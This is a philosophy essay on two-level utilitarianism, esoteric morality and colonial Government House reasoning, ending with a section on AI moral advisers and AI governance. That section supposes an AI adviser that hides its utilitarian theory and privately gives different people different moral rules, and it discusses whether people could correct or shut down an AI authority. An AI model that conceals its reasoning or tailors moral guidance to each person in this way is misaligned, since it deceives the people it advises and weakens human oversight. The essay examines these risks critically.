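But Pitts also finds that many of Bentham's arguments against colonies owed little to utilitarianism. He appealed to fairness, glory and the way power corrupts those who hold it. If she is right, his opposition to empire is a weaker defence of utilitarianism. Skelton suggests that Bentham may have chosen some of these arguments to suit his audience, and that his utilitarianism was less direct than Pitts supposes. The argument about corruption, at least, fits utilitarianism easily, since corrupt rulers do harm.

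Bentham also changed his mind about whom he needed to convince. Schultz (2017), in *The Happiness Philosophers*, recounts Bentham's 1781 dream of founding a sect of "utilitarians", in which he told a great nobleman to save the nation by following his book, and then to give the king a page of it. Schultz writes that in later life Bentham put his hopes less in nobles and kings and more in democracy.

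### Governor Eyre

In October 1865 black Jamaicans rebelled at Morant Bay, and the British governor, Edward Eyre, sent in troops. The troops killed 439 people and flogged hundreds, according to an account quoted in Schultz's *Mill and Sidgwick, Imperialism and Racism* (2007). Eyre blamed George William Gordon, a member of the colony's assembly, and had him taken from Kingston, where the ordinary courts were open, to the area under martial law. A military court there condemned Gordon, and soldiers hanged him.

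J. S. Mill, by then a member of Parliament, chaired the Jamaica Committee, which tried to have Eyre prosecuted for murder. Charles Darwin and Herbert Spencer supported the committee, while Thomas Carlyle, Charles Dickens and Alfred Tennyson defended the governor. An English grand jury refused to send Eyre to trial. In an 1866 letter, which Schultz quotes, Mill complained of the "sympathy of officials with officials" and of the upper classes' feeling that they must put down resistance to authority by any means.

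This was a remarkable thing for a former colonial official to say, and it is evidence against the view that Mill trusted whoever governed. But he did not conclude that Britain should give up its colonies. J. Joseph Miller, whose essay Skelton discusses, argues that Mill thought colonial rule should serve the colonised, and that he attacked Eyre for practising an arbitrary despotism that served only the colonisers.

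Scholars also dispute whether Mill was a racist. Varouxakis says he was not, because he did not believe that races differ in fixed, inherited ways. The philosopher David Theo Goldberg calls him a "polite" racist, because he did think that black people were temporarily inferior because of their history. Schultz holds that the word "racist" fits both Mill and Sidgwick on some plausible definitions. Whether or not the word fits, Mill's belief was enough to justify ruling people without asking them. Since he thought the inferiority was temporary, somebody had to judge when it was over, and in practice the colonial government did so.

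### Whether the theory was to blame

Williams wrote of "important colonialist connections". He would have been wrong if he had meant that utilitarianism led to British colonial rule, because the East India Company took over the revenues of Bengal in 1765, when Bentham was seventeen and had published nothing. Nor did the theory by itself lead its followers to support the empire, since Bentham did not support it.

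Yet two of utilitarianism's best-known exponents helped to run India, and three defended colonial rule by its results. Schütze (2023) argues that the younger Mill's ideas about civilisation and international law gave the utilitarian project a "specifically imperialist dimension". Utilitarianism is best described as having excused the empire, because it supplied a form of argument in which enough improvement could make up for the lack of consent. Sidgwick, like Bentham, recognised no natural right that would have ruled this argument out from the start.

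The argument also depended on the factual claim that Indians or Jamaicans could not yet govern themselves well. The Mills and Sidgwick accepted this claim, but Bentham did not. A utilitarian could correct the mistake by learning more, but the colonial rulers had an interest in remaining ignorant, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's example of the administrators shows.

Campbell (2010), in *Mill's Liberal Project and Defence of Colonialism from a Post-Colonial Perspective*, traces Mill's views on colonies largely to his principle of liberty. If Campbell is right, liberalism has colonial connections too, and Williams's remark is a weaker objection to utilitarianism in particular. Williams's phrase fairly describes what leading utilitarians did and wrote, but it is a much weaker argument that anyone who accepts the theory must think like a governor.

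### What colonial subjects lacked

Goodin is right that there is nothing sinister about an official who reasons from averages and sets general rules. The Ministry of Transport does this when it requires seat belts, and few people regard that as colonial rule. The Company's officials in London reasoned the same way, but the people they governed could do less about the rules.

Drivers who object to the seat belt law can vote against the government that passed it, but Indians had no vote for the British Parliament or for the Company's directors, whom its shareholders elected. A driver fined unfairly can go to a court independent of the minister. Colonies had courts too, and a rich litigant could sometimes appeal to London, but Gordon's case shows how easily a governor could bypass them when it mattered most.

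Drivers can also read the accident figures and dispute them. Mill's office in London sent its instructions in English to British officials, and most of the people the instructions affected had no chance to see them. This did not require a doctrine of secrecy like Sidgwick's. Bentham and Mill generally favoured publicity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they mostly had the British public in mind.

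Finally, the minister has to wear a seat belt himself. Hare's moral legislators live under the principles they choose, and an ordinary civil servant mostly does too. James Mill helped to govern India without ever going there, so if a land tax was too high, he did not have to pay it.

These are differences of degree, and a government can treat some people at home much as it would treat colonial subjects. A migrant who cannot vote, has no right of appeal and never learns why an official refused her application is in a similar position, even if the official's ministry is otherwise a model of democratic administration.

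## Whether one person can hold both levels at once

Hare's two-level theory avoids dividing people into two classes only if the same person can think at both levels. Williams doubted that anyone could do this without a kind of "willed forgetting".

Suppose Clare visits her friend Martin every Thursday while he is in hospital with a broken hip. She goes out of loyalty, but she has read Hare and believes loyalty is worth having only because of its results. If Williams is right, she has to put this belief out of her mind before she reaches the ward.

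He might be right for either of two reasons. Clare's loyalty and her belief might contradict each other, in which case she is inconsistent even if she never notices. Or they might be consistent but hard to maintain together, because the belief gradually weakens the loyalty. Philosophers can find out whether there is a contradiction by working out what loyalty and the theory each commit her to, but whether the belief weakens the loyalty is a question about human psychology.

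### The exchange of 1988

Williams and Hare argued about this directly in *Hare and Critics* (1988), a volume of essays on *Moral Thinking*. Hare answered his critics in brief notes, explaining that scholars commonly treat Plato and Aristotle the same way.

In "The Structure of Hare's Theory", Williams objected that moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation", and not just a "black-box mechanism" for getting good outcomes in confusing conditions. Clare sees a friend who is bored and in pain, while an archangel would see preferences to satisfy and would regard Clare's loyalty as a means of satisfying some of them. Williams held that nobody can combine these two ways of seeing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made much the same objection.

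Hare anticipated the objection that one person cannot hold both levels at once. In *Moral Thinking*, he compared the moral agent to a commander in battle, who can think at the same time about tactical details, the aim of victory, and principles he learned in training, such as economy of force. He made a similar argument in his 1988 comments. He also wrote in the book that he did his own moral thinking this way, though he admitted that in difficult situations intuitions pull a person in different directions, and critical thinking perhaps in yet another.

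The commander example shows that people can think about means and ends together, which nobody doubted. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the commander's principles are only rules of thumb, and Hare had said that moral principles are not rules of thumb. The commander feels no compunction about spreading his forces out when he has a good reason to.

The captain in *The Cruel Sea* is a better example. His anguish suggests that he sees the shipwrecked men as men even while he weighs their lives against others. But he can do both without regarding his pity as a useful device, which Hare's theory would require him to do if he reflected on it.

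### Whether the two attitudes contradict each other

Much of Clare's loyalty cannot contradict her belief, because it involves no claim about what is ultimately valuable. She likes Martin, wants to cheer him up, and would feel bad if she stayed away. She can have all these feelings while thinking they are worth having only for their results.

Clare's principles need not contradict the theory either. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, explains that for Hare a critical principle overrides other considerations, while an intuitive principle can be overridden. Clare can therefore hold that one ought to visit sick friends and still miss a Thursday visit, just as Ruth broke her promise to her sister.

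Clare has a problem if, like Anna, she is also convinced that letting her friend down would be bad in itself, which Hare's theory denies. She contradicts herself if she means the same thing by "bad" on the ward as she does when she reflects calmly.

One might reply that she never holds both thoughts at once, because she does her critical thinking on Sundays and visits Martin on Thursdays. Levy (1994), in *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism*, a discussion of Hare and Williams in *Utilitas*, considers this defence and remarks that if it can work at all, it is "a sort of mystification". Levy is surely right, because two beliefs do not become consistent when somebody holds them on different days. A person who relies on the interval to avoid noticing the conflict is doing roughly what Williams meant by willed forgetting. Levy's discussion therefore supports Williams on this point.

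The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests another solution: intuitive thinking could have its own moral concepts. Clare could then call it "bad" to leave Martin alone in a sense that still applies when she has decisive reason to do it. This would make good sense of compunction, but it raises a new problem for Hare, who held that anyone who sincerely accepts a moral judgement is moved to act on it. He has to explain how Clare can accept the verdict of her intuitive concepts while also accepting a contrary verdict that she clearly remembers from critical thinking.

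Levy also discusses tastes, which are easier to reconcile with the theory. A man who loves the sea can learn that his love comes from childhood holidays and go on loving it without inconsistency. Loyalty is partly like this, but Clare would think worse of a friend who never visited Martin, though not of someone who disliked the sea.

So whether there is a contradiction depends on which beliefs her loyalty includes. Many loyal people have probably never considered whether disloyalty is bad in itself or only because of its effects. They just think it would be rotten to leave a friend lying there on his own. Somebody like this can accept Hare's theory without giving up any belief she already had. Someone who firmly believes that friendship has a value beyond all preferences would have to change her mind about either friendship or the theory.

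### A friend who would change if loyalty did harm

Even if Clare is consistent, her belief might still weaken her motive. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton described how this could be avoided. His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead a life that does the most good, but acts out of love, friendship and habit rather than calculating at every step. This person's commitment to consequentialism means that he would try to change his way of life if he came to think it was not morally defensible.

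In Railton's example, Juan is devoted to his wife, Linda, and says simply that he loves her. When a friend asks how this fits his moral views, he adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. Juan makes an extra journey to see Linda when she is low, although the money might do more good if given to charity. Railton accepted that this journey could be wrong by the consequentialist criterion, but that Juan might still do best to be the sort of man who makes it.

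Clare's belief could work in the same way. A woman who sings in a choir because she loves it would stop if singing began to damage her throat, but the state of her throat is not her reason for singing. Clare would try to become less loyal if she found that loyalty generally did harm, but on an ordinary Thursday she visits Martin because he is her friend. Her loyalty also does more good this way, since Martin would get less comfort from a visitor who had come to promote the general welfare. Hare wrote that mutual love and affection, without which "our life would have few joys", are impossible without the right dispositions.

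Martin might still be uneasy to learn that her loyalty was conditional, though almost everyone's is. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, imagines that Satan will inflict untold suffering on humanity unless somebody gives up a commitment. Williams did not admire fanatics, and a person who refused even then would be a dangerous one.

On Venkatesh's reading, Williams thought that being committed to a project was incompatible with treating its abandonment as a live alternative. Clare can know that she would desert Martin to save humanity without wondering each week whether to desert him. The same distinction explains Williams's case of Jim, who can save nineteen of twenty prisoners from execution by shooting one himself. Hare took the case as an attempt to refute utilitarianism by showing that it recommends the wrong act, but Williams thought the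 utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do. He was more interested in what Jim would have to be like to regard his horror of killing as one satisfaction among others.

In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, a thesis defending utilitarianism, Venkatesh argues that this psychological problem is harder for utilitarians than most other versions of Williams's objection. A utilitarian has to regard her own projects impartially, which makes it unclear in what sense they are still hers. But Venkatesh derives this impartiality from using utilitarianism as a decision procedure, and Clare does not use it as one when she visits Martin. The problem therefore affects her mainly in her cool hour, and would affect her at the hospital only if it carried over from then. Venkatesh also answers Williams by stressing how much any person's projects depend on other people. Somebody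 who sees her projects this way might find it less strange to weigh them with everyone else's.

The case is harder if the food bank rings one Thursday to say that it is short of volunteers. Martin has other visitors that day, and Clare can see that a shift at the food bank would do more good. Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, quotes Williams, who wrote in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that an agent in this position "has no thought to fall back on" except that the disposition is useful. That is a weak answer to someone who has just shown that a different act would be more useful today.

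But Clare also thinks that Martin is expecting her. If Railton is right, she can act on that thought while admitting that the shift would be the better act. This is uncomfortable but possible. Plenty of people buy cinema tickets while believing that they ought to give the money away. But their example doesn't show whether someone could live like this for years, over things she cares about much more than films, without losing either her loyalty or her belief in the theory.

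### Moral education

Whether one person can hold both levels at once depends partly on how often she has to think critically. Hare told his critics in 1988 that people facing real risk and uncertainty should normally decide at the intuitive level. If critical thinking is rare, it may cause only occasional strain. McDonough, a philosopher of education, argues that it cannot be rare. He calls an upbringing on Hare's lines "schizophrenic", using the word loosely to mean a divided mind.

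His argument starts from the claim that a simple rule can settle little by itself. McDonough had heard of a judge who dismissed a child's evidence in a sexual assault trial because she said it had happened "millions of times". "Ignore exaggerated testimony" may be a good rule, but the judge applied it stupidly. Moral principles need judgement too. Clare cannot work out from "Be kind to your friends" alone whether to admit to Martin that he looks dreadful.

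McDonough argues that if Hare's intuitive principles are rigid enough to follow without judgement, they are too crude for adult life. If they require judgement, Hare's only method for supplying it is act-utilitarian thinking, which people must then use nearly all the time. Hare came close to accepting this in a comment on the philosopher William Frankena. Using the example of learning to suffer fools gladly, he said that we should end up applying the utilitarian method "to pretty well all our acts to some degree". McDonough concludes that Hare's pupils have to be archangel and prole at the same time, rather than alternating between the two.

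McDonough also uses a case that Hare took from Williams. A man has escaped from a burning aircraft and can go back for one person, either his son or a distinguished surgeon who would save many lives. Hare expected the man to save his son, because he had rightly been brought up to put his family first. But by the critical standard, he ought to have saved the surgeon if he could be sure of the facts. McDonough finds it perverse that a good upbringing should lead a man to do what is wrong by his own theory.

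Hare could answer that no upbringing gets every case right, and that raising children to abandon their parents for surgeons would do far more harm than good. This defends the upbringing by its results, but the man still has to live with both verdicts, and it is not obvious whether he could do so without coming to resent one of them.

McDonough's other argument assumes that, for Hare, any judgement beyond the mechanical application of a rule must be utilitarian. Hare's defenders can question this. Clare can decide what to say to Martin by thinking about what he is like and what would comfort him, without adding up anyone else's preferences. The philosopher J. O. Urmson, another contributor to *Hare and Critics*, thought that people deal with the father's broken picnic in much this way, by weighing several considerations of which the general welfare is only one. Hare rejected such weighing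 because he thought it had no method. McDonough's criticism would have had less force if Hare had allowed more of this weighing at the intuitive level and used critical thinking to check occasionally whether people's judgement was leading them astray.

McDonough prefers Aristotle, whom he reads as treating rules like crutches that a person with mature judgement can do without. On this view, Clare would never have to set aside what she has learned about friendship in order to reason at a higher level. She would weigh it against the general welfare, and neither would automatically override the other. But McDonough offers no evidence about children, so he has shown at most that Hare's scheme would teach two conflicting standards, not that this would harm pupils. Many children already learn at home that they should always tell the truth, and later that they should thank relatives for presents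 they dislike.

### Williams's own difficulty

Smyth argues that Williams cannot use the gap between the two levels against Hare, because Williams's own philosophy has the same gap. Williams wrote in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that ethical thought "has no chance of being everything it seems". He thought that even a successful justification of ethics would show only that it is good for people to be disposed to make certain judgements, and would not directly show that those judgements are true, as they seem to the people who make them.

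On Smyth's account, someone who examines a disposition from the "outside" in effect tries to justify it to an imaginary person who lacks it. If that person cares nothing for Martin, Clare cannot justify her loyalty by appealing to his jokes or their twenty years of friendship. She has to show that loyalty serves something else the person values. Her justification is therefore indirect and differs from what moves her on Thursdays, whether or not she is a utilitarian.

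Smyth borrows a political example from the philosopher Edward Craig. People who fear violent death set up a king to protect them from it. When a rebellion breaks out, the king orders them into battle, where they are very likely to die violently. If they are loyal only because he keeps them safe, they will run away, and he will be unable to protect anyone. They need a loyalty that goes beyond their reason for having a king, just as Clare needs one that goes beyond her theory.

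If every reflective person is in this position, putting people there is not a special fault of Hare's theory. Smyth even counts it as a merit, because the theory then describes ordinary ethical experience correctly. He thinks Williams fell into the same difficulty in *Truth and Truthfulness* when he tried to show that truthfulness is valuable in itself by connecting it with science, political freedom and authenticity. Smyth considers this another indirect justification, because it explains the value of truthfulness by its relation to other things.

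Smyth's argument shows that the gap alone does not refute Hare, but not that every gap does equal damage. Williams had written that some ethical outlooks stand up to reflection better than others, especially those that rely on "thick" concepts such as cruelty or loyalty, which both describe and judge conduct. A truthful person who reads Williams learns that truthfulness is closely connected to several other things she cares about. Clare learns from Hare that her loyalty is one way of satisfying preferences, and that she should give it up if she finds a better way. What Clare learns seems more likely to unsettle someone, though Williams did not establish this.

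Smyth's real case is awkward for both sides. In a 2014 book on Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended esoteric morality in a chapter they said they arguably should not have written. They justified publishing it by arguing that silence would make both Sidgwick's position and utilitarianism look indefensible. Smyth replies that an esoteric utilitarian ought to welcome that impression, and suspects that they published because they love philosophy. He is guessing at their motives, but if he is right, two people who had thought about utilitarianism for years were still devoted to their work for its own sake. That is some evidence that the theory does not destroy such commitments. It is also evidence that people may misdescribe those commitments to keep the theory.

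### What would settle the psychological question

Hare's report of his own thinking is evidence too, but he had a theory to defend, and he knew how easily people deceive themselves. Researchers could compare how often people who accept his theory and people who do not visit friends in hospital. But the utilitarians might have been more or less attached to their friends before they read Hare, and the number of visits would not show why anyone went.

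A better test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to three courses. The first would teach that loyalty does good and is also valuable in itself, the second that it is valuable only for its results, and the third something unrelated. Over the next few years, the researchers would record how often the volunteers kept inconvenient commitments to friends, and ask the friends whether they had noticed any change. If loyalty declined after the second course but not after the first, this would support Williams, whose argument is about people who value loyalty only for its results.

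If the volunteers' loyalty did not decline, Williams could say that they had stopped thinking about the theory. To test this, the researchers could remind some of them of the theory just before a visit that had become inconvenient. If the reminder made them more likely to cancel, their loyalty had depended on forgetting the theory. If it made no difference, they could apparently keep both attitudes in mind, as Hare claimed.

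Such an experiment would still not test the case Hare cared about most, that of people who grow up with both kinds of thinking. An average result could also hide differences between individuals. If nine people in ten stayed as loyal as before and the tenth became a worse friend, Hare would be right about most people, but a utilitarian would have the kind of reason Sidgwick described to keep the theory from the tenth.

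## Whether differences in ability bring the elite back

Even if Hare was right that one person can think at both levels, some people will do the critical thinking better than others, as he accepted. In the 1976 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he wrote that the nearer people come to the archangel, the more they can "chance their arm" and break a principle in an unusual case. If able people may break rules that everyone else should keep, they begin to look like the people with exceptional qualities whom Sidgwick described.

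### One criterion, two instructions

Nadia and Tom work in a large office where colleagues often confide in them. The rule is to keep confidences. Occasionally it would be better to break one, for example when somebody is about to resign over a misunderstanding that the manager could clear up in five minutes. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the theory works.

Suppose that breaking the rule does 10 units of good in 5 per cent of cases and 20 units of harm in the rest. Nadia and Tom each spot 80 per cent of the cases in which they should speak. They differ in their rate of false alarms, which is how often they speak when they should keep quiet.

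In 1,000 cases, there are 50 in which speaking is better. Each of them spots 40 of these and does 400 units of good, or 0.4 per case. In the other 950 cases, silence is better. Tom's false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, so he speaks in 95 of them and does 1,900 units of harm. His net result is −1.5 per case. Nadia's rate is 1 per cent, so she does only 190 units of harm, and her net result is +0.21 per case. For any false-alarm rate *f*, the result per case is:

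(0.05 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.95 × 20 × *f*) = 0.4 − 19*f*

This is zero when *f* is about 2.1 per cent. Above that rate, a person does better to keep every confidence than to judge each case, and below it the reverse is true. Tom should therefore keep to the rule, and Nadia should judge each case.

The economist Ronald Heiner proposed a similar test in 1983 to explain why people's behaviour is so regular. According to Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, Heiner's "reliability condition" allows an action only if the expected gain from choosing it when it is right exceeds the expected loss from choosing it when it is wrong. People who often misjudge their situation therefore do better choosing from a small set of actions, even though this rules out some that would help in rare circumstances.

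Now suppose that colleagues who see Nadia pass on confidences start to do so too, and do it badly, which lowers her average result by 0.3 units per case. Breaking the rule openly then gives −0.09 instead of +0.21, while breaking it secretly still gives +0.21. She should therefore tell the manager when she can do so unseen, and otherwise say nothing. Becoming a better judge would not remove this reason for secrecy. Even someone who spotted every exception and never raised a false alarm would gain 0.5 in secret and only 0.2 in the open.

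The same utilitarian criterion can thus require two people to act differently, and require one of them to hide what she does. Hare's reply that everyone plays both roles does not prevent this, because it is true of both Nadia and Tom. But while the figures give Nadia a reason to make exceptions in her own conduct, they give her no authority to decide what Tom or anyone else should do. She may also be a poor judge of when to break other rules. Someone who knows when to break a confidence may be bad at judging when she can safely drive home after a party.

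### Whether Nadia can know that she is reliable

The example gives Nadia's error rate, but in real life she would have to find it out. As Hare put it, "we have to know ourselves (empirically)".

The evidence is hard to get. By a common statistical standard, Nadia could rule out a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent only after about 140 cases in which silence was right and she never decided to speak. Even if her true rate were 1 per cent, she would have only about a one in four chance of getting through that many cases without a false alarm. She also has to know which of her decisions were mistakes. If she speaks to the manager and her colleague stays, she may never learn whether he would have stayed anyway. The self-deception that Hare called "cooking" can also distort her record, since someone who talks herself into betraying a confidence can also talk herself into thinking that it turned out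 well. And if Munzer is right that even the keenest philosophers may be unable to tell when they are thinking critically, they cannot reliably count how often they do it correctly.

A few people's mistakes about themselves can also cancel out everyone else's gains. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in the office reason like Nadia and 900 like Tom, and that anyone who feels reliable may judge for himself. If each person faces one case, the 100 gain a total of 21 units. But if only 14 of the 900 wrongly count themselves among the 100, those 14 lose 21 units, which cancels the gain. The same arithmetic applies to Nadia's private decision if her only evidence is that she feels reliable, because she has to consider how many people feel the same and are wrong.

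This is a strong utilitarian reply to an elite that appoints itself. It is weaker against people whose ability others have tested, but they often don't need secrecy. Trained ambulance drivers, unlike other drivers, may go through a red light in an emergency. Few people imitate them, because the training shows who qualifies and the siren shows that the exception applies only to the ambulance. Unequal ability leads to secrecy mainly where the public cannot tell the able from those who merely think they are able, which is also where the able have the most reason to doubt themselves.

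### Discovery, second opinions and practice

Someone who thinks secrecy wrong in itself, as Hooker generally does, will object without calculating anything, but a utilitarian has to ask how likely discovery is. Nadia breaks the rule about 50 times in 1,000 cases, for a total gain of 210 units, or about 4.2 per breach. Suppose that one breach in 20 is discovered, and that each discovery does 100 units of harm because people in the office stop confiding in one another. The expected harm is then 5 units per breach, which is more than the gain, so she should keep to the rule. If only one in 50 is discovered, the expected harm is 2 units, and her secret breaches still do more good than harm. Hare would also subtract something for her colleagues' desire not to be deceived.

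McDonough reports that Hare answered his own version of the case about killing a patient for organs by saying that real doctors could hardly ever be sure enough that everyone involved would keep quiet. This argument is more convincing for a killing in a hospital, which several people would have to keep secret, than for speaking privately to the manager.

Secrecy also makes it harder to get a second opinion. Suppose Nadia tells Tom the story without names, and speaks to the manager only if he agrees. Together they catch 64 per cent of the genuine exceptions, which gains 0.32 units per case. They both raise a false alarm in only one case in 1,000, which loses about 0.02. The net gain is 0.30, compared with 0.21 when she decides alone, even though Tom is a much worse judge than she is. Even two people like Tom, neither of whom should decide alone, would gain 0.13 per case if each could veto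 the other.

These results assume that the two people's mistakes are independent. If Nadia and Tom share prejudices, his agreement adds little, and the same is true of agreement within a small group whose members think alike. Nadia also needs to tell only Tom, so the calculation supports consulting somebody but falls well short of supporting telling everyone.

A utilitarian does have some reason to want critical thinking to be common, since second opinions are worth more from people who have practised forming them. But Tom should not practise by breaking confidences whenever it seems best to him, because he would lose 30 units over twenty cases. Even if he then became as good as Nadia, he would need about 140 more cases to make up the loss. McDonough compares the two levels in Hare's theory to tennis players reacting by instinct during a match and studying the videotape afterwards. Tom can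 likewise keep the confidence today and ask next week whether he should have. He will learn faster if Nadia explains how she decides, which she cannot easily do while hiding that she ever breaks the rule.

### Parents and teachers

Parents choose rules for their children partly because children reason less well. Hare called moral upbringing a compromise, made necessary by "the coarseness of the pupil's discrimination" and by the educators' inability to predict "the scrapes he will get into". The rules are therefore simple partly because the parents have limits too.

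A six-year-old lacks most of the protections that Indians lacked under the East India Company. She cannot vote on her bedtime, appeal to an independent court or effectively dispute the evidence about sleep, and her parents do not go to bed at half past seven themselves. Yet hardly anyone would equate their authority over her with colonial rule.

A child, unlike a colonial subject, will grow up. McDonough, who rejects Hare's scheme for other reasons, grants that its rules are not authoritarian insofar as pupils also learn the critical thinking they need to revise them, and quotes Hare's remark that "moral development is a development toward critical thinking". But the promise of later freedom is not enough, because John Stuart Mill also thought of British rule as a preparation for self-government. The important difference is who decides when the preparation is over. The colonial government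 decided this in India, but parents cannot delay the age at which their child legally becomes an adult.

She also grows up among families with different rules. Sen and Williams pointed out that utilitarianism, as a theory of public choice, assumes a supreme body that chooses for the whole society, and that a state can exist without one. No such body chooses what every parent teaches. If her parents bring her up badly, she can learn something better from her friends, and the rest of society does not share her parents' mistake.

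Her later review may not be free, because at eighteen she will examine her principles with feelings that her parents implanted to protect those principles. Any effective upbringing implants such feelings to some extent, whether or not the parents are utilitarians. A better test of her freedom is whether she can reach a conclusion her parents dislike and act on it. Parents who taught her to think critically only so that she would agree with them would be closer to Williams's governor.

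McDonough also compares Hare's principles to Plato's "noble lies" for the "benighted masses". The comparison is unfair to a teacher who simplifies now and means to explain later, though it would be fairer to one who never expects to explain. Suppose a school teaches all its seven-year-olds to keep promises, but discusses the reasons and exceptions at fifteen only with the top set. The other pupils leave with the rules and no practice in examining them, and their later mistakes seem to prove that the school was right about them. Tom's figures show that he should not act on his own calculations, but they do not justify the school's silence, because he can know why the rule exists and still keep it. The school would need evidence that the explanation made these pupils less likely to keep their promises, and it could hardly get that without explaining the reasons to some of them.

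### Lawmakers

Laws apply to people who have already grown up. If the office in the example were a whole society, a lawmaker would probably choose one strict rule for everybody. For each case that all 1,000 people face, that rule would give up the 21 units that the 100 good judges would have gained. Letting everyone use their own judgment would lose 1,329 units, because the other 900 would do so much harm. A utilitarian lawmaker therefore has little reason to create a privileged class of rule-breakers, at least where nobody can reliably test who belongs in it.

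But the lawmaker still chooses the rule, and his reliability matters more than Nadia's. If he misjudges a law, he may harm everybody who has to obey it, whereas her misjudging a case harms a colleague and perhaps a few others.

Hare's theory makes such mistakes harder to discover because it counts the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused, which may differ from their actual ones. Sen and Williams noted that most utilitarians regard non-utilitarian outlooks as confused, so preferences based on those outlooks might not count. If people object that a law is unjust, a lawmaker who thinks he reasons better than they do could assume they would drop the objection if they thought more clearly, and so dismiss some of the best evidence that he is wrong.

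Hare's theory does not require him to do this. He cannot observe what people would want if they were better informed, so he has to start from what they say they want, and he has the same motive as anyone else to "cook" the corrections. This is a utilitarian reason to let the public vote him out, even if most voters reason less well than he does. Tom's veto improved Nadia's decisions even though he was the worse judge, because he made different mistakes. Similarly, voters who live under a law are likely to notice harms the lawmaker overlooked.

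## Whether AI reasoners guiding human rule-followers would repeat the colonial arrangement

Voters can correct a lawmaker partly because he has the same kind of mind as they do and usually has to live under the laws he passes. Hare's reply to Williams depends on a similar equality, since everyone is sometimes the archangel, who thinks critically, and sometimes the prole, who follows everyday principles. If an AI system did the critical thinking and people took their everyday principles from it, different beings would fill the two roles, and Hare's reply would no longer work.

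Such a system would be an AI critical reasoner. No philosopher seems to have described one in Hare's terms or called it a Government House, so the comparison is an inference from what Hare and Williams wrote about people. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argued that safety requires powerful machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, but they also feared "ethical overlords" who might keep people in "a well-curated moral zoo" without their noticing that they were confined. Sætra's *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020) gives a qualified defence of letting AI govern.

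A few people have tried to give AI a role in government on a small scale. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), mentions a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who ran in 2024 with a chatbot he had built, and an AI "minister" in Albania. An AI critical reasoner might well be utilitarian. Tasioulas writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that the aim of fulfilling human preferences as far as possible has gained considerable influence in the ethics of AI. Hare's critical thinking has much the same aim.

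Whether people guided by AI would resemble colonial subjects depends on how the guidance is set up. Colonial rulers were a separate class who understood the rules better than their subjects did. They held the power, could conceal their reasons, and gave their subjects little chance of appeal. An AI system could reproduce all of these features or hardly any.

### An adviser that people can refuse

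Elena's father has dementia. Every evening he asks when his wife will be home, although she died four years ago. Elena grew up believing that people should be kind and should not lie, and she can't see how to do both. She asks an AI adviser, which describes three options. If she tells him the truth, he will grieve as if for the first time and forget by morning. If she says his wife is out shopping, he will probably settle, but Elena will be lying every night. She could also ask him to talk about his wife, which may comfort him without a lie. The adviser recommends trying this first and lying if it fails.

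Elena can compare each of these reasons with what she knows of her father. She may decide never to lie to him, whatever the adviser recommends. She is still doing her own critical thinking, with help, and Hare allowed that people may take some of their principles from others they trust. Voinea, Landes and Uszkai want artificial moral advisers to serve as a source of inspiration, not as an authority. They also point out that applying any moral theory takes interpretation and attention to the situation, so Elena would have some thinking left to do even if she accepted the adviser's principle entirely.

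The reasons on Elena's screen may not be the ones that produced the advice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that researchers can now find individual features inside large AI models but cannot yet explain the models' decisions. Still, a good reason for comforting an old man is good wherever it came from, just as a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. The greater danger is that the adviser leaves out something that would have changed her mind.

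A utilitarian adviser could have grounds for giving people different moral rules. Suppose Elena could comfort her father with a lie, and her brother Paul lies easily whenever the truth is inconvenient. By Sidgwick's reasoning, it might be best to recommend the lie to Elena but to tell Paul that he must never lie to their father. Sidgwick's utilitarian would have had to choose whom to tell what, and those people might then tell each other what he had said, but an adviser that millions of people consult in private can give each of them a different morality.

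People can work out a government's policy from what its officials have done, as Goodin argued, but Elena sees only the advice she receives. Myers and Everett (2024) found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust utilitarian advisers, so the adviser's designers may also want to hide its moral theory. Concealment is therefore possible even in this mild arrangement, and to detect it, someone would have to compare the advice that many people receive.

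In other respects Elena is unlike a colonial subject. She can ignore the adviser, ask a nurse, or try a different system. These freedoms would be worth less if she had relied on the adviser so long that she no longer knew how to begin without it, or if all her friends also got their opinions from it.

### Rules that people cannot check

Suppose Elena's father moves into a care home. The company that owns it uses an AI system to derive rules for the staff from the records of many thousands of residents. One rule is that nobody may mention a resident's dead spouse after four in the afternoon. Nobody at the home could work through the records, and even the system's designers cannot say why the system chose four o'clock.

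The staff know that they don't know the reasons for the rule, so nobody is deceiving them and the rule meets Williams's ideal of transparency. But a carer who thinks the rule is wrong is hardly better off than if the company were hiding something, because she cannot find a mistake in reasoning she cannot follow.

She may not need to follow it. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", under which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The carer already has reason to keep the residents from distress, and she can see whether they are calmer in the evenings. People accept building regulations for much the same reason.

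However, a track record covers only what someone has chosen to measure. If the company counts distressed evenings, the rule may do very well, but the figures will not include the man who would have liked to talk about his wife at bedtime, even if it made him cry. Raz also limited his account to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves, and Rost doubts they could do this with an authority far more capable than they are.

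Rost proposes six tests for any AI system in a governing role: whether its authority is legitimate, whether it is accountable, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its decisions, whether its powers stay within necessary limits, and whether the arrangement holds up under stress. He applies these tests to existing institutions that voters do not directly control, including central banks, and then to an imagined superintelligent authority with limited powers, which fails four of the six.

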